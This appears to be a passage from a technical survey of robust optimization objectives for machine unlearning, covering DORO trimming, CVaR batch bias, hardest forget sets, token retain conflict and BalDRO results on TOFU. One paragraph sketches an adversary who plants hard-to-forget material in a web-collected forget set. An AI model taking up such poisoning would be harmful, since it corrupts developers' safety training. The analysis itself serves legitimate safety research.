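The best settings on CelebA were α = 0.2 and ε = 0.005, with batches of 400. At each step, the algorithm discarded the two worst images and trained on roughly the next 80. Discarded images returned to the pool and could be used in later steps.

Trimming helped CVaR on all three data sets. On CelebA it recovered ten of the twelve points of average accuracy that CVaR had lost, and raised worst-group accuracy to 72.2%. The evidence is weaker on the other two. The gain over average training is 0.3 points on COMPAS, and on CivilComments the 95% confidence intervals of the two methods overlap. On CelebA, the χ² version of DORO had a lower average accuracy than plain χ²-DRO, although Zhai and colleagues write that DORO consistently improves both average and worst-group accuracy. Part of DORO's advantage over CVaR may come from having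 one more constant to tune.

Later researchers have kept the idea. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, filter out poorly fitting observations during training. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, extend trimming to models that predict the time until an event such as death. In these models, each patient's loss depends on other patients, so a program cannot simply sort patients by their individual losses. In their simulations, a robust method without trimming was still unstable on contaminated data. On language model training, *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites DORO alongside older tools from robust statistics, such as the median of several group means, which a few extreme values cannot move far.

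### The guarantee and its limit

Zhai and colleagues prove their guarantee for data of the form

observed data = (1 − ε) × clean data + ε × anything at all

where ε is at least the true share of errors. The DORO objective is the lowest CVaR that one can reach by removing a fraction ε of the observed data, and the way to reach it is to remove the highest losses. Suppose the mean squared loss on clean data is at most σ². Then the model that minimizes the DORO objective has a CVaR on clean data that exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

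(2σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε))

With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 2.0σ. This is loose, since a model with a mean squared loss of σ² can have a CVaR of at most σ/√α, or about 3.2σ. With the CelebA settings of α = 0.2 and ε = 0.005, the bound falls to 0.7σ. It also assumes that training finds the true minimum, which Zhai and colleagues say is generally difficult for neural networks.

No other method could do much better than DORO, because the data cannot show whether the worst examples are errors or genuine, and this matters for hazards. Zhai and colleagues' proof uses a choice between two models. Suppose model C has a loss of 0 on 99% of the data and 10 on the remaining 1%, while model D has a loss of 0.5 on everything. If the 1% are errors, C's CVaR on the clean data is 0, against 0.5 for D. If they are genuine, C's CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.01 × 10/0.1 = 1, again against 0.5 for D. The observed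 losses are identical in the two cases, so either choice is 0.5 worse than the other in one of them. DORO with ε = 0.01 always picks C because it treats the worst 1% as errors.

On CelebA, a small increase in trimming can be enough to remove the smallest group from a batch. That group, blond men, makes up about 0.85% of the training images, so a batch of 400 contains three or four. Trimming at ε = 0.005 removes two images from each batch. At ε = 0.01 it removes four, which could include every blond man in the batch. Zhai and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose with ε up to 0.005 and then fell. They conjecture that about 0.5% of the images are noise, but the fall might equally mean that stronger trimming began to discard the group the method should protect.

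### Choosing α and the final model

In theory, α should match the smallest group's share of the data. On CelebA, however, the best α was between 0.1 and 0.25, depending on the method, which is 12 to 30 times the share of blond men, the smallest group. CVaR's results depended heavily on α. Its accuracy on the worst group was 66.4% with α = 0.1 but only 49.9% with α = 0.2, lower than with training on the average loss.

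Choosing a good α, or even a good epoch, takes group labels, which CVaR was supposed to make unnecessary. Zhai and colleagues saved a model after every epoch (more often on CivilComments) and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They also tried three ways of choosing without group labels. When they kept the model with the highest average accuracy, CVaR-DORO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 72.2% to 45.4%, about the same as the 45.8% that average training reached when its model was also chosen that way. Choosing the model with the lowest CVaR objective gave 39.8%, and choosing the one with the lowest DORO objective gave 41.3%. DORO's entire advantage on CelebA therefore depended on group labels in the validation set.

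Zhai and colleagues add that, by a theorem of Hu and co-authors, no rule for choosing a model without group labels can do better than choosing by average accuracy for every possible set of groups. *Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark study of data with shifting subgroups, chooses models by their accuracy on the worst class when the groups are unknown. In 2025 Zhai still listed how to choose a model as an open problem.

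### Small batches

Much of the instability remained after trimming. With DORO, the standard deviation of CVaR's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 16.8 points, still about twice that of training on the average loss. Some of the remaining instability may come from using small batches, because each training step estimates the tail of the whole data set from only a few examples.

In a batch of 16 examples with α = 0.1, the tail is 1.6 examples. The worst example gets a weight of 0.625, the second worst gets 0.375, and the other fourteen contribute nothing to the gradient. If the examples' gradients are independent and have equal variance, the variance of the CVaR step is 0.625² + 0.375² = 0.53 times that of a single example. Averaging all sixteen would reduce this to 0.06, so the CVaR step has 8.5 times the variance of the average. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) proved more generally in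 *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the variance is at most proportional to 1/(αb) for a batch of b examples.

The batch estimate of CVaR is also too low on average. CVaR is a minimum over thresholds t. Let t* be the threshold that gives the minimum on the full data. On any batch, the minimum over t is at most the value at t*. With t* fixed, the formula is an ordinary average over examples, so its mean over random batches equals the full-data CVaR. The mean of the batch estimates therefore cannot exceed the full-data CVaR, and it is usually lower. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, which also applies to KL-based DRO. Because the logarithm is concave, β × log(mean of exp(loss/β)) is too low on average when the mean comes from a batch.

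Estimates of CVaR from small batches can average well below the true value. Suppose 10% of the examples have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, so that CVaR at α = 0.1 is 1. A random batch of 16 contains no hard examples 19% of the time and one 33% of the time, which gives estimates of 0 and 0.625. The remaining 49% of batches give the correct value of 1, so the average estimate is 0.69. For losses in a fixed range, Levy and colleagues bound the bias by a multiple of 1/√(αb), where b is the batch size, so keeping the same bound with a smaller α requires a proportionally larger batch.

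In practice the bias may matter less than this suggests. Levy and colleagues used features from existing neural networks to train linear classifiers for handwritten and typed digits and for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Training ended close to the optimum with nearly every batch size above ten, seemingly because the batch objective has a lower value than the true one but nearly the same minimizer. They also built an estimator that removes nearly all of the bias by occasionally drawing a much larger batch and correcting for the difference, but its extra variance made training slower than with ordinary batches.

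These results may not carry over to unlearning, where runs can be very short. Removing a tenth of TOFU's fictional authors involves 400 questions, so ten epochs in batches of 16 would take only 250 steps, which leaves little time for the noise to average out. Small batches also interfere with trimming. With b = 16 and ε = 0.01, εb = 0.16 rounds down to zero, so DORO discards nothing and is identical to CVaR. To discard one example per batch, ε has to be at least 0.0625.

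### Errors in a forget set

Zhai and colleagues studied classifiers, so applying their results to the removal of hazardous knowledge is an inference. In a classifier, a wrong label causes a high loss because it contradicts what the model has learned from other examples. In unlearning, the forget loss is high when the model still gives a text a high probability, so the errors to worry about are harmless texts put in the forget set by mistake, such as a page of basic chemistry in a collection about toxins. If the retain set relies on the same chemistry, the retain loss will keep restoring what the forget loss removes, and the page will remain among the examples with the highest loss. A question with a wrong answer is probably less of a problem under SimNPO, because the model gives that answer a low probability from the start and its forget loss is already low.

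Suppose a forget set has 1,000 texts, ten of which are harmless chemistry texts. Training has reduced the forget loss to 0.1 on the other 990, but the harmless ten remain at 0.9. The average objective gives those ten texts 1% of the weight. CVaR gives them 10% at α = 0.1 and all of it at α = 0.01. KL-based DRO gives them 20% at a temperature of β = 0.25 and 97% at β = 0.1. As the model forgets the other texts more thoroughly, a larger share of its training goes toward removing harmless chemistry knowledge.

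The available evidence on flawed forget sets is reassuring, but it covers only average objectives and sets in which every text belongs. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7b-beta, a 7-billion-parameter language model, using NPO and RMU. RMU pushes the model's internal representation of a forget text toward a random vector. The results changed little when they hid up to about 30% of the words in each text, or when they had a language model rewrite the texts, with or without a hidden watermark. Wang and colleagues suggest that the key terms in a text drive the forgetting and survive such changes.

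Somebody could also plant errors on purpose. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) analyses an adversary who inspects the data and replaces a fraction ε of them with arbitrary data. If a developer collects forget texts from public websites, such an adversary could add useful material that is hard to forget, and a tail objective would then do the most damage to the model's knowledge of that material.

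Trimming would protect the harmless chemistry, but it could also protect the most dangerous text in the set. A hazardous fact may resist unlearning because it appears often in the training data or because useful knowledge depends on it. If that fact has the highest forget loss, DORO discards it from every batch large enough for trimming to take effect. In the earlier example of ten items, trimming 10% excludes the one item that model B still remembers, so B scores 0.05 and model A scores 0.20 at any α. Trimming would therefore hide the kind of item that a developer adopted CVaR to catch.

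This drawback is more serious for hazards than for photographs. DORO can discard a few pictures of blond men at each training update because the model learns about the group from the others. But a forget set may contain only one text on a critical step in a hazardous process, and if DORO discards it, no similar text remains to train the model to forget that step.

### Reviewing the tail or widening it

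The developer cannot tell from the losses whether a text is an error or a hazard, so an expert could read the texts with the highest forget losses after a first training run and remove the harmless ones. In a forget set of 1,000 texts, the worst 5% would be 50 texts. The developer could then train again on the tail without trimming, because most of the errors would be gone.

Expert time is the main constraint. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) describes good forget sets as labour-intensive to build and hard to extend to new subjects, and proposes having a language model write them in the style of a textbook. Such sets may well contain more harmless background material, which would make a review of the tail more useful. Reading only the tail takes far less expert time than checking the whole set, but the tail changes after each run, so one reading may not be enough.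 Experts may also disagree about texts with both harmful and beneficial uses.

Using a larger α limits the damage from errors without requiring experts. If a fraction ε of the forget set consists of errors, CVaR can give them at most ε/α of the weight. In the example with ten harmless texts, raising α from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts their weight from 100% to 4%. It also makes each step less noisy, because more examples contribute to the gradient. But it lowers the maximum weight of a single dangerous text from 10% to 0.4%, which weakens the protection against a single surviving hazard.

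On CelebA, DORO reached 72% rather than 45% on the worst group because the researchers could check each saved model against labelled groups. This suggests that a developer could also ask the experts to mark the most dangerous items in a separate validation set, and then keep the saved model that retains the least knowledge of them.

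## Examples that even a retrained model still gets right

A harmless text put in the forget set by mistake can resist unlearning because the model needs the same knowledge for the retain set, and so can an example that belongs in the forget set. In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched several image collections for the training examples hardest to unlearn. In one collection, they found about 17,000 images that a retrained model classified correctly even though it had never been trained on them. A high forget loss on such images does not mean that the unlearning method has failed, yet a worst-case objective would concentrate on them.

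### Searching for the hardest forget set

Researchers usually test unlearning on randomly chosen images. Fan and colleagues found that the results vary from one random choice to the next and reveal little about the worst case, so they had an optimizer choose the forget set. If p is the probability that a model gives to an image's correct label, the search consists of two nested problems:

inner: find the model that minimizes (sum of log p over the forget set) − (sum of log p over the retain set)

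outer: choose the m images for the forget set that maximize the sum of log p over the forget set, given the inner problem's model

The inner problem is gradient ascent with a retain loss. The outer problem is to find the images on which the resulting model stays most confident.

An exact search would have to differentiate through a whole training run to track how each change in the selection changes the unlearned model. Fan and colleagues avoid this by using only the sign of each gradient component in the inner training. A tiny change in the selection almost never flips a sign, so the derivative of the unlearned model with respect to the selection is zero almost everywhere. They also let each image belong to the forget set to a degree between 0 and 1. Each outer step shifts the selection toward images that the current unlearned model classifies with a low loss, and at the end the m images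 with the highest degrees form the forget set. Using only the signs ignores how the choice of images affects the model, so even harder forget sets may exist.

### What the retrained model gets right

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. The table shows how often a retrained model misclassified the forget set when Fan and colleagues removed a tenth of the training data. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet have more classes than CIFAR-10.

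| | Errors on a random forget set (%) | Errors on the hardest set found (%) | Test accuracy, random / hardest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.28 | 0.00 | 94.4 / 94.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.06 | 0.13 | 74.5 / 75.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 36.40 | 0.78 | 63.7 / 64.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the model retrained on 45,000 images made no mistakes on the other 5,000. The error rate was also zero when the researchers removed 1%, 5% or 20% of the data, and it stayed at zero up to 34%. Sets they found with one network were also harder than random sets for three others, which suggests that the cause is mostly in the data.

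A membership inference test predicts from a model's behaviour whether an image was in its training data. On the random CIFAR-10 set, the test classified 12.86% of the forget images as unseen. On the hardest set it classified none as unseen, so a developer who relied on this test would reject the retrained model even though it had never seen those images.

Removing most of a class leaves the retrained model fewer similar examples to learn from. When Fan and colleagues removed 90% of the images in a tenth of the ImageNet classes, the retrained model misclassified 72.9% of the removed images for random classes and 45.9% for the classes hardest to unlearn.

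In one experiment, researchers made an image generator unlearn ten of 100 prompts, each of which combined one of ten objects with one of ten painting styles. After unlearning a random ten, the generator no longer produced the requested pictures. After unlearning the ten hardest to unlearn, it could still paint horses in the style of Van Gogh, for example. The researchers did not retrain a generator for comparison, but the remaining prompts probably included horses in other styles and other objects in Van Gogh's style, so the model could combine the two.

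### Why the retained data are enough

Fan and colleagues trained new classifiers on everything except the set of images that was hardest to unlearn. These classifiers did about as well as ones trained on subsets that specialized methods had picked for their usefulness. On CIFAR-100, leaving out the hardest 5% or 10% even gave higher test accuracy than training on all the data. The hardest images are therefore largely redundant for training.

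In CelebA, the hardest set for unlearning contained a large share of blond women, for whom the gender shortcut gives the right hair colour. Group DRO gives the most weight to blond men, for whom the shortcut gives the wrong hair colour. So the worst examples for unlearning and for a classifier can come from nearly opposite groups.

For linear regression there is an exact formula. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, compare a model trained on n examples with one retrained after a deletion. If the developer deletes a single example, their result becomes

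error of the retrained model on that example = (1 + k/n) × error of the original model

The number k, called the forget self-leverage, measures how distinctive the example is given the retained data. It is large when the example's input points in a direction that few retained inputs share. If r retained examples have exactly the same input, k/n is at most 1/r, so with a hundred of them, deleting the example raises the error by at most 1%. For neural networks the formula is only an approximation near the retained model, but it shows how a model can still get an example right after being retrained without it.

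### Matching a retrained model or removing a capability

Whether these examples count as failures depends on the goal. When someone wants their data deleted, the usual goal is to match the retrained model. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", reserves it for this goal. The unlearned model should then lose any useful ability that the retrained model loses and keep whatever the retrained model keeps, including the correct labels of those 5,000 images.

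Actively forgetting examples that a retrained model still gets right can be counterproductive. Zhao and colleagues study an objective that combines gradient ascent on the forget data with a loss on the retained data. When the forget data has zero weight, the retrained model minimizes this objective. In their linear analysis, any positive weight generally moves the outputs away from the retrained model's.

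A developer who wants to remove a dangerous capability has a different goal, because a user who gets a working answer doesn't care which training text it came from. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the standard that restoring the capability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) compares unlearned models with one trained after filtering out all content directly related to the capability. That content may include far more than the listed forget examples. The comparison makes sense only if somebody can say which data to filter, so *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) limits its definition of unlearning to concepts and behaviours for which removing a well-defined part of the training data gives a meaningful comparison.

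The gap between the goals also appears in language models. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) tested a TOFU model that had never trained on the forget set. When the model was asked directly, a language model judged that it still revealed specific information from 23.75% of the forget answers. Asked how the city of Baku had inspired one invented author, it mentioned the city's rich history and lively atmosphere, much as the real answer does. NPO reduced the leakage to 8.5%, but it also lowered the retain-set score from 0.995 to 0.486 and produced answers very unlike those of the retrained model. By the retraining standard, this is over-forgetting. A developer removing hazards might welcome the lower leakage but not the lower retain-set score.

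Examples that are hard under one goal can also be easy under the other. Fan and colleagues ran their search backwards to find the easiest set, and the retrained model misclassified 43.2% of it. A model fine-tuned on the retain set misclassified 28.9%, and one with only its last layer fine-tuned misclassified 0.1%. These methods came much closer to retraining on the supposedly hardest set, where the model should keep its right answers. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, explain why for a noisy form of training. They bound how much a single example can change the trained model, and the number of fine-tuning steps that is enough to approach retraining grows with the logarithm of that bound. An example that the retained data make redundant changes the model little, so it needs few steps. *MUBox* (2025) concludes that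 every method it tested fails on its worst-case forget set, but it also reports that the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set is 3 points higher there, so part of the apparent failure is what deletion should produce.

Forcing a model to get redundant examples wrong lowers its accuracy on other images. Fan and colleagues tested boundary shrinking, which trains the model on wrong labels for the forget images. On the hardest CIFAR-10 forget set, it produced errors on 29.8% of the images, but test accuracy fell to 72.1%, compared with 94.7% for the retrained model. When the forget set was random, test accuracy was 87.5%. Another method, which assigns random labels, did little damage but left 98% of the hardest set correctly classified, even though the membership test marked 97% of that set as unseen. Fan and colleagues call this a false sense of effectiveness, and the results lead them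 to question whether retraining should define exact unlearning at all.

A developer who has only the model and the forget set may be unable to tell what a retrained model would do. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) gives the example of a learner that stores only the leftmost positive point on a line and uses it as a threshold. A data set with positive points at 3 and 4 produces the same model as one with positive points at 3 and 9, because the threshold is 3 in both cases. After the point at 3 is deleted, retraining gives a threshold of 4 in the first case and 9 in the second, so a new point at 5 is positive in the first and negative in the second. No method can match both retrained models without information about the retained data.

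### The retain conflict of a token

Before asking for more forgetting, a developer would like to know what it will cost. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, define this cost for single tokens. In a forget text, names and dates may carry the unwanted knowledge, while punctuation and words such as "the" would appear anyway. The retain conflict of a token is

minimum over θ of { (retain loss − its lowest possible value) + (forget loss of the token − its lowest possible value) }

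If one model can reach both lowest values, the conflict is zero, and the model can forget the token without doing worse on the other objective. Otherwise, the conflict is the smallest total shortfall any model can achieve. The definition for a set of tokens sums their forget terms, so adding a token never lowers the conflict.

Computing this would take a separate training run for each token. Yüce and colleagues instead fix the number of tokens to forget, then choose the tokens and the model together to minimize the total loss. With the number fixed, the lowest total loss for any selection is a constant plus that selection's conflict. Suppose all the tokens carrying the unwanted knowledge have a lower conflict together than any structural token has alone. Then any selection that includes a structural token has a higher total loss than one made up only of tokens that carry the knowledge. The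 best selection therefore contains only tokens that carry the knowledge, provided there are at least as many of them as the fixed number. Yüce and colleagues acknowledge that tokens in natural language may not separate so clearly into these two groups.

The practical method, ATWU, scores each token with a linear function of the model's internal state and alternates between updating the scores and updating the model. DRO sets weights to make the weighted forget loss as high as possible, while ATWU does almost the reverse and sets them to make the total loss low. ATWU therefore tends to leave alone whatever would raise that loss a lot if forgotten. That is sensible for the word "the", but it could also spare a hazardous fact that is entangled with useful knowledge.

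Yüce and colleagues compared the scores with reference labels on TOFU. ATWU ranked a token that carried the knowledge above a structural one about 75% of the time, against 50% for random scores. Scores that rise with the probability the model still gives to a token did so only 33% of the time, so the tokens that looked least forgotten were mostly structural. A tail objective applied to single tokens would therefore probably target the wrong ones. These scores don't show whether the same is true of whole answers.

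They then measured forgetting as the percentage drop in a judge's score for the worst answer over several phrasings, and subtracted the percentage lost on retain questions. When they removed a tenth of TOFU's invented authors from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ATWU scored 95.2 − 3.5 = 91.7 and NPO scored 48.0 − 5.0 = 43.0. On RWKU, a benchmark about real public figures, they removed ten people from the small model Phi-3-mini. ATWU scored 81.4 − 22.7 = 58.7 and NPO scored 47.6 − 39.1 = 8.5. Every method tested on both benchmarks lost more on RWKU's retain questions. The two tests used different models, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but invented authors probably have fewer ties to the rest of a model's knowledge than real people do. TOFU may therefore understate how much other knowledge a model loses when real hazards are removed.

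Even when the right tokens are found, the score depends on the forget loss. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the reference labels gave a net score of 39.5 with gradient ascent and 86.2 with a forget loss that has a floor. All these results come from single runs.

### The gradient dot product

*How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of hardness that takes far less computation, the dot product r·f. Here r is the gradient of the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and f is the gradient of the same loss on the forget set. A small change d in the parameters changes the two losses by about r·d and f·d. Unlearning should raise the loss on the forget set without raising it on the retain set, which is difficult when r and f point in similar directions.

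At each step, Chen and colleagues' algorithm, HAMU, searches for a change of limited length that raises the loss on the forget set by a required amount with the least damage to the retain set. They prove that, for gradients of given lengths, this least damage never falls as the gradients' dot product rises. Two thresholds follow, which are easiest to state using c, the cosine of the angle between r and f. Let s be the required increase as a fraction of the largest increase possible in one step.

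- If c ≤ −s, training on the retain set alone produces enough forgetting.
- If c > √(1 − s²), every step that forgets enough also damages the retain set.

With s = 0.5, the second threshold is 0.87, so damage is unavoidable only when the gradients are within 30 degrees of each other, compared with 64 degrees when s = 0.9. Forgetting more slowly can therefore avoid some damage at each step, though it takes more steps.

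Chen and colleagues tested the measure on CIFAR-10 with forget sets that ranged, in five stages, from one complete class to a random mixture of all ten. The forget sets' estimated hardness rose almost linearly with the degree of mixing, with a correlation of 0.994 for one version of HAMU and 0.986 for another. At 75% mixing, only HAMU noticeably improved results on either the forget set or the retain set without harming the other. With a completely random mixture, the version that requires forgetting also worsened performance on the retain set. Hardness also rose during training, so a value measured at the start of a run may underestimate it.

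A repeat of the test used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and a variant of TOFU. Adding paraphrases of the forget examples to the retain set raised the average hardness from 0.00040 to 0.00061. A model retrained on that retain set would presumably know many of the answers, so making another model match it would not remove the knowledge.

The dot product uses gradients averaged over a batch, so a single entangled item among many easy ones may hardly affect it. A developer concerned with the worst cases could compute it for each forget item separately. The values would still apply only to that model, because models differ in how entangled their knowledge is. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared models that vary in how separately they store biology knowledge and other knowledge. At the same level of forgetting, the most disentangled models lost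 about a quarter as much on the retain set as the most entangled one.

### A constructed example of leveling down

This example uses invented numbers to show what a worst-case objective can do when one item is much more entangled than another. Two forget items each start with a residual of 1, and training reduces the residuals to 1 − a and 1 − b, where a and b lie between 0 and 1. The retain loss is (a² + 9b²)/2, so the same amount of forgetting adds nine times as much retain loss for the hard item as for the easy one. The retain weight λ is 0.5.

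The average objective is

1 − (a + b)/2 + (a² + 9b²)/4

Its derivatives with respect to a and b are −1/2 + a/2 and −1/2 + 9b/2, so the minimum is at a = 1 and b = 1/9, or about 0.11. This removes the easy item completely but leaves a residual of 0.89 for the hard one.

The minimax objective replaces the mean residual with the larger one:

max(1 − a, 1 − b) + (a² + 9b²)/4

If a is larger than b, the hard item sets the maximum, and forgetting the easy item further adds to the retain loss without lowering the maximum. Training therefore restores the easy item until a = b. With both equal to t, the objective is 1 − t + 5t²/2, which is lowest at t = 0.2, where both residuals are 0.8. The hard item's residual has fallen only slightly, from 0.89 to 0.80, while the easy item has gone from completely forgotten to almost intact.

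Philosophers use the term "leveling down" for achieving equality by making the better-off worse off. The minimax objective mostly does that here, although the hard item gains a little. Part of the difference comes from the exchange rate, λ. At λ = 0.5, the minimax solution has a retain loss of 0.20, against 0.56 for the average. If the developer lowers λ to 0.3, the minimax objective also reaches a retain loss of 0.56, and both residuals fall to 0.67. That is a real improvement for the hard item, but the easy item does worse than under the average objective. Comparisons at the same λ can therefore mislead, and a fair test would compare the objectives at the same damage to the retain set.

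### Keeping the easy item forgotten

Several changes to the objective reduce leveling down. The table shows their effect on the same two items, first at λ = 0.5 and then with λ adjusted to give a retain loss of 0.56.

| Forget objective | Residuals at λ = 0.5, easy / hard | Retain loss | Residuals at a retain loss of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.00 / 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.00 / 0.89 |
| Maximum | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.67 / 0.67 |
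| Half mean, half maximum | 0.50 / 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.75 |
| Maximum first, then the other item | 0.00 / 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.67 / 0.67 |
| Mean excess over a threshold of 0.3 | 0.30 / 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.74 |

Mixing the mean with the maximum gives every item some weight, so forgetting the easy item always improves the objective. In this example, though, the solution stays at 0.8 for both items until the mean makes up more than 20% of the mixture. With equal shares of the mean and the maximum, and the same damage as the average objective, the mixture brings the hard item down to 0.75 and leaves the easy one at 0.25.

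Another option is to minimize the worst residual, hold it there, and then reduce the second-worst. This gives residuals of 0 and 0.8, which is better than the minimax solution on the easy item and no worse on the hard one. But it more than triples the retain loss, from 0.20 to 0.68. If the developer sets a fixed limit on damage and treating the worst item reaches it, there is no room for the second step. The method is most useful when forgetting the other items adds little damage.

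A threshold for each item stops the forgetting once it has gone far enough. With a threshold of 0.3, the easy item stops at 0.3 instead of falling to 0, which reduces retain loss. This doesn't change the hard item's residual at λ = 0.5, but the developer can now lower λ to about 0.21 for the same total retain loss, which reduces that residual to 0.74. The forget loss that Yüce and colleagues use has a similar effect on token probabilities. It has the form pˢ log p, where s is a positive constant, and is lowest at p = exp(−1/s). With s = 0.25, training stops pushing a token's probability down once it reaches about 1.8%.

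The two goals need different thresholds. If the goal is to match a retrained model, the threshold should be whatever residual that model shows. For the hard item that might be 0.9, in which case even the average objective's 0.89 is slightly too much forgetting. If the goal is to remove a capability, the threshold should depend on how dangerous the item is and, for dual-use knowledge, also on how much its legitimate users would lose.

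If reweighting can't bring the hard item to an acceptable threshold without unacceptable damage, changing the data might. A developer can move paraphrases of a hazardous text from the retain set to the forget set, along with facts from which the model could work out the answer. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) tested including such supporting facts, using the language model Qwen3.5-27B and 236 forget examples in each condition. Including them raised the effectiveness of NPO with a retain term from 0.716 to 0.883, while the score for preserving nearby knowledge fell from 0.924 to 0.891. With gradient ascent alone, effectiveness rose only from 0.871 to 0.926, and the score for nearby knowledge fell from 0.857 to 0.745.

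## BalDRO, a worst-case objective for language model unlearning

BalDRO reweights each forget example at every training step according to how well the model can still reproduce it, and leaves the forget and retain sets themselves unchanged. Shao and colleagues published it in January 2026 as an addition to existing forget losses such as NPO and SimNPO. They report better forgetting on two benchmarks with little loss of general ability. However, nearly all their evidence consists of scores for the forget set as a whole, and the main score barely changes if the model can still reproduce a few answers perfectly.

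### Forgetting at different speeds

Shao and colleagues designed BalDRO to correct the uneven forgetting they had seen under NPO. They measured forgetting by perplexity, which indicates how poorly the model predicts a text and rises as the model forgets it. Each answer's perplexity levelled off at a different epoch, so no single stopping point works for all of them.

How often a fact appeared in the model's original training data strongly affects how hard it is to unlearn, according to a finding by Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach that Shao and colleagues cite. A developer could set each fact's weight by counting its appearances but often doesn't have the training data, whereas BalDRO needs only the current forget losses.

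### Two ways to weight a batch

Both variants of BalDRO work on one batch at a time and leave the retain loss unchanged. BalDRO-G computes the forget loss of each example in the batch, keeps the half with the highest losses and takes a training step on their mean. Shao and colleagues describe this as an approximation to group DRO, but group DRO uses groups fixed in advance, while BalDRO-G picks a new half from every batch. The mean of the highest half of the losses is the batch's CVaR at α = 0.5.

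This is a mild worst-case objective, because no example can count for more than twice its equal share. Shao and colleagues chose half the batch to avoid the instability of training on a single worst example. They say an appendix validates this choice, but it contains only sample answers.

BalDRO-DV uses the weights of KL-based DRO, which are proportional to exp(loss/β). How uneven these become depends on the temperature β and also on NPO's sharpness constant γ. Substituting the NPO loss gives

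exp(loss/β) = (1 + (p/p₀)^γ)^(2/(γβ))

An answer still at its original probability p₀ therefore gets 2^(2/(γβ)) times the weight of a completely forgotten one. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the second benchmark that BalDRO's developers used, sets γ to 0.1 for NPO. The table applies that value to a batch of 16 answers, one untouched and 15 forgotten.

| Forget objective | Untouched answer's share of the weight |
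|---|---|
| Plain NPO | 6% |
| BalDRO-G | 12.5% |
| BalDRO-DV, β = 10 | 21% |
| BalDRO-DV, β = 5 | 52% |
| BalDRO-DV, β = 2 | 99% |
| BalDRO-DV, β = 1 | over 99.9% |

The two variants can therefore differ greatly in strength. But with γ = 1, β = 2 would give the untouched answer only 12% of the weight, about as much as BalDRO-G gives it, so a value of β means little without the value of γ.

### How TOFU measures forgetting

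Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built the *TOFU* benchmark by having the language model GPT-4 invent fictional authors and write questions and answers about them. They fixed details such as each author's birthplace and parents' jobs beforehand, because the authors in an early draft were too similar. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 questions and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. Since these authors appear in no other training data, fine-tuning the base model on only the remaining authors gives a true retrained model with little compute.

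For each forget question, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio:

truth ratio = (mean per-token probability of five wrong answers) / (per-token probability of the right answer, reworded)

The wrong answers follow the same template as the right one, with the facts changed. A model that retains the fact assigns a higher probability to the right answer, so its ratio is low. The rewording matters because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence in the training data.

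Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the retrained one. For each value x, the test compares the share of each model's ratios at or below x, and it takes the largest gap between the two shares. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

Model utility measures what the model keeps by combining the probability of the right answer, the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the right one, and a score based on the truth ratio. Maini and colleagues compute each of these on the retained authors, on real authors and on general facts about the world, and take the harmonic mean of the nine numbers. A single low number pulls a harmonic mean down sharply, a safeguard that forget quality lacks. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one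 of 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.48.

### Results on TOFU

Shao and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They added BalDRO to NPO, to SimNPO and to SatImp, a token-weighted loss from Yang and colleagues. The table shows their results for forgetting two authors. The gap column lists the largest gap, calculated back from each forget quality. Because there are 40 forget questions, this gap is always a multiple of 1/40.

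| Method, 1% of TOFU | Forget quality | Largest gap (fortieths) | Model utility | Extraction strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.000 | 0 | 0.627 | 0.072 |
| NPO | 0.766 | 6 | 0.578 | 0.098 |
| NPO + BalDRO-G | 0.919 | 5 | 0.613 | 0.063 |
| NPO + BalDRO-DV | 0.990 | 4 | 0.582 | 0.059 |
| SimNPO | 0.405 | 8 | 0.564 | 0.085 |
| SimNPO + BalDRO-G | 0.579 | 7 | 0.565 | 0.063 |
| SimNPO + BalDRO-DV | 0.579 | 7 | 0.592 | 0.052 |
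| SatImp | 0.001 | 17 | 0.534 | 0.204 |
| SatImp + BalDRO-G | 0.097 | 11 | 0.600 | 0.161 |
| SatImp + BalDRO-DV | 0.007 | 15 | 0.548 | 0.452 |

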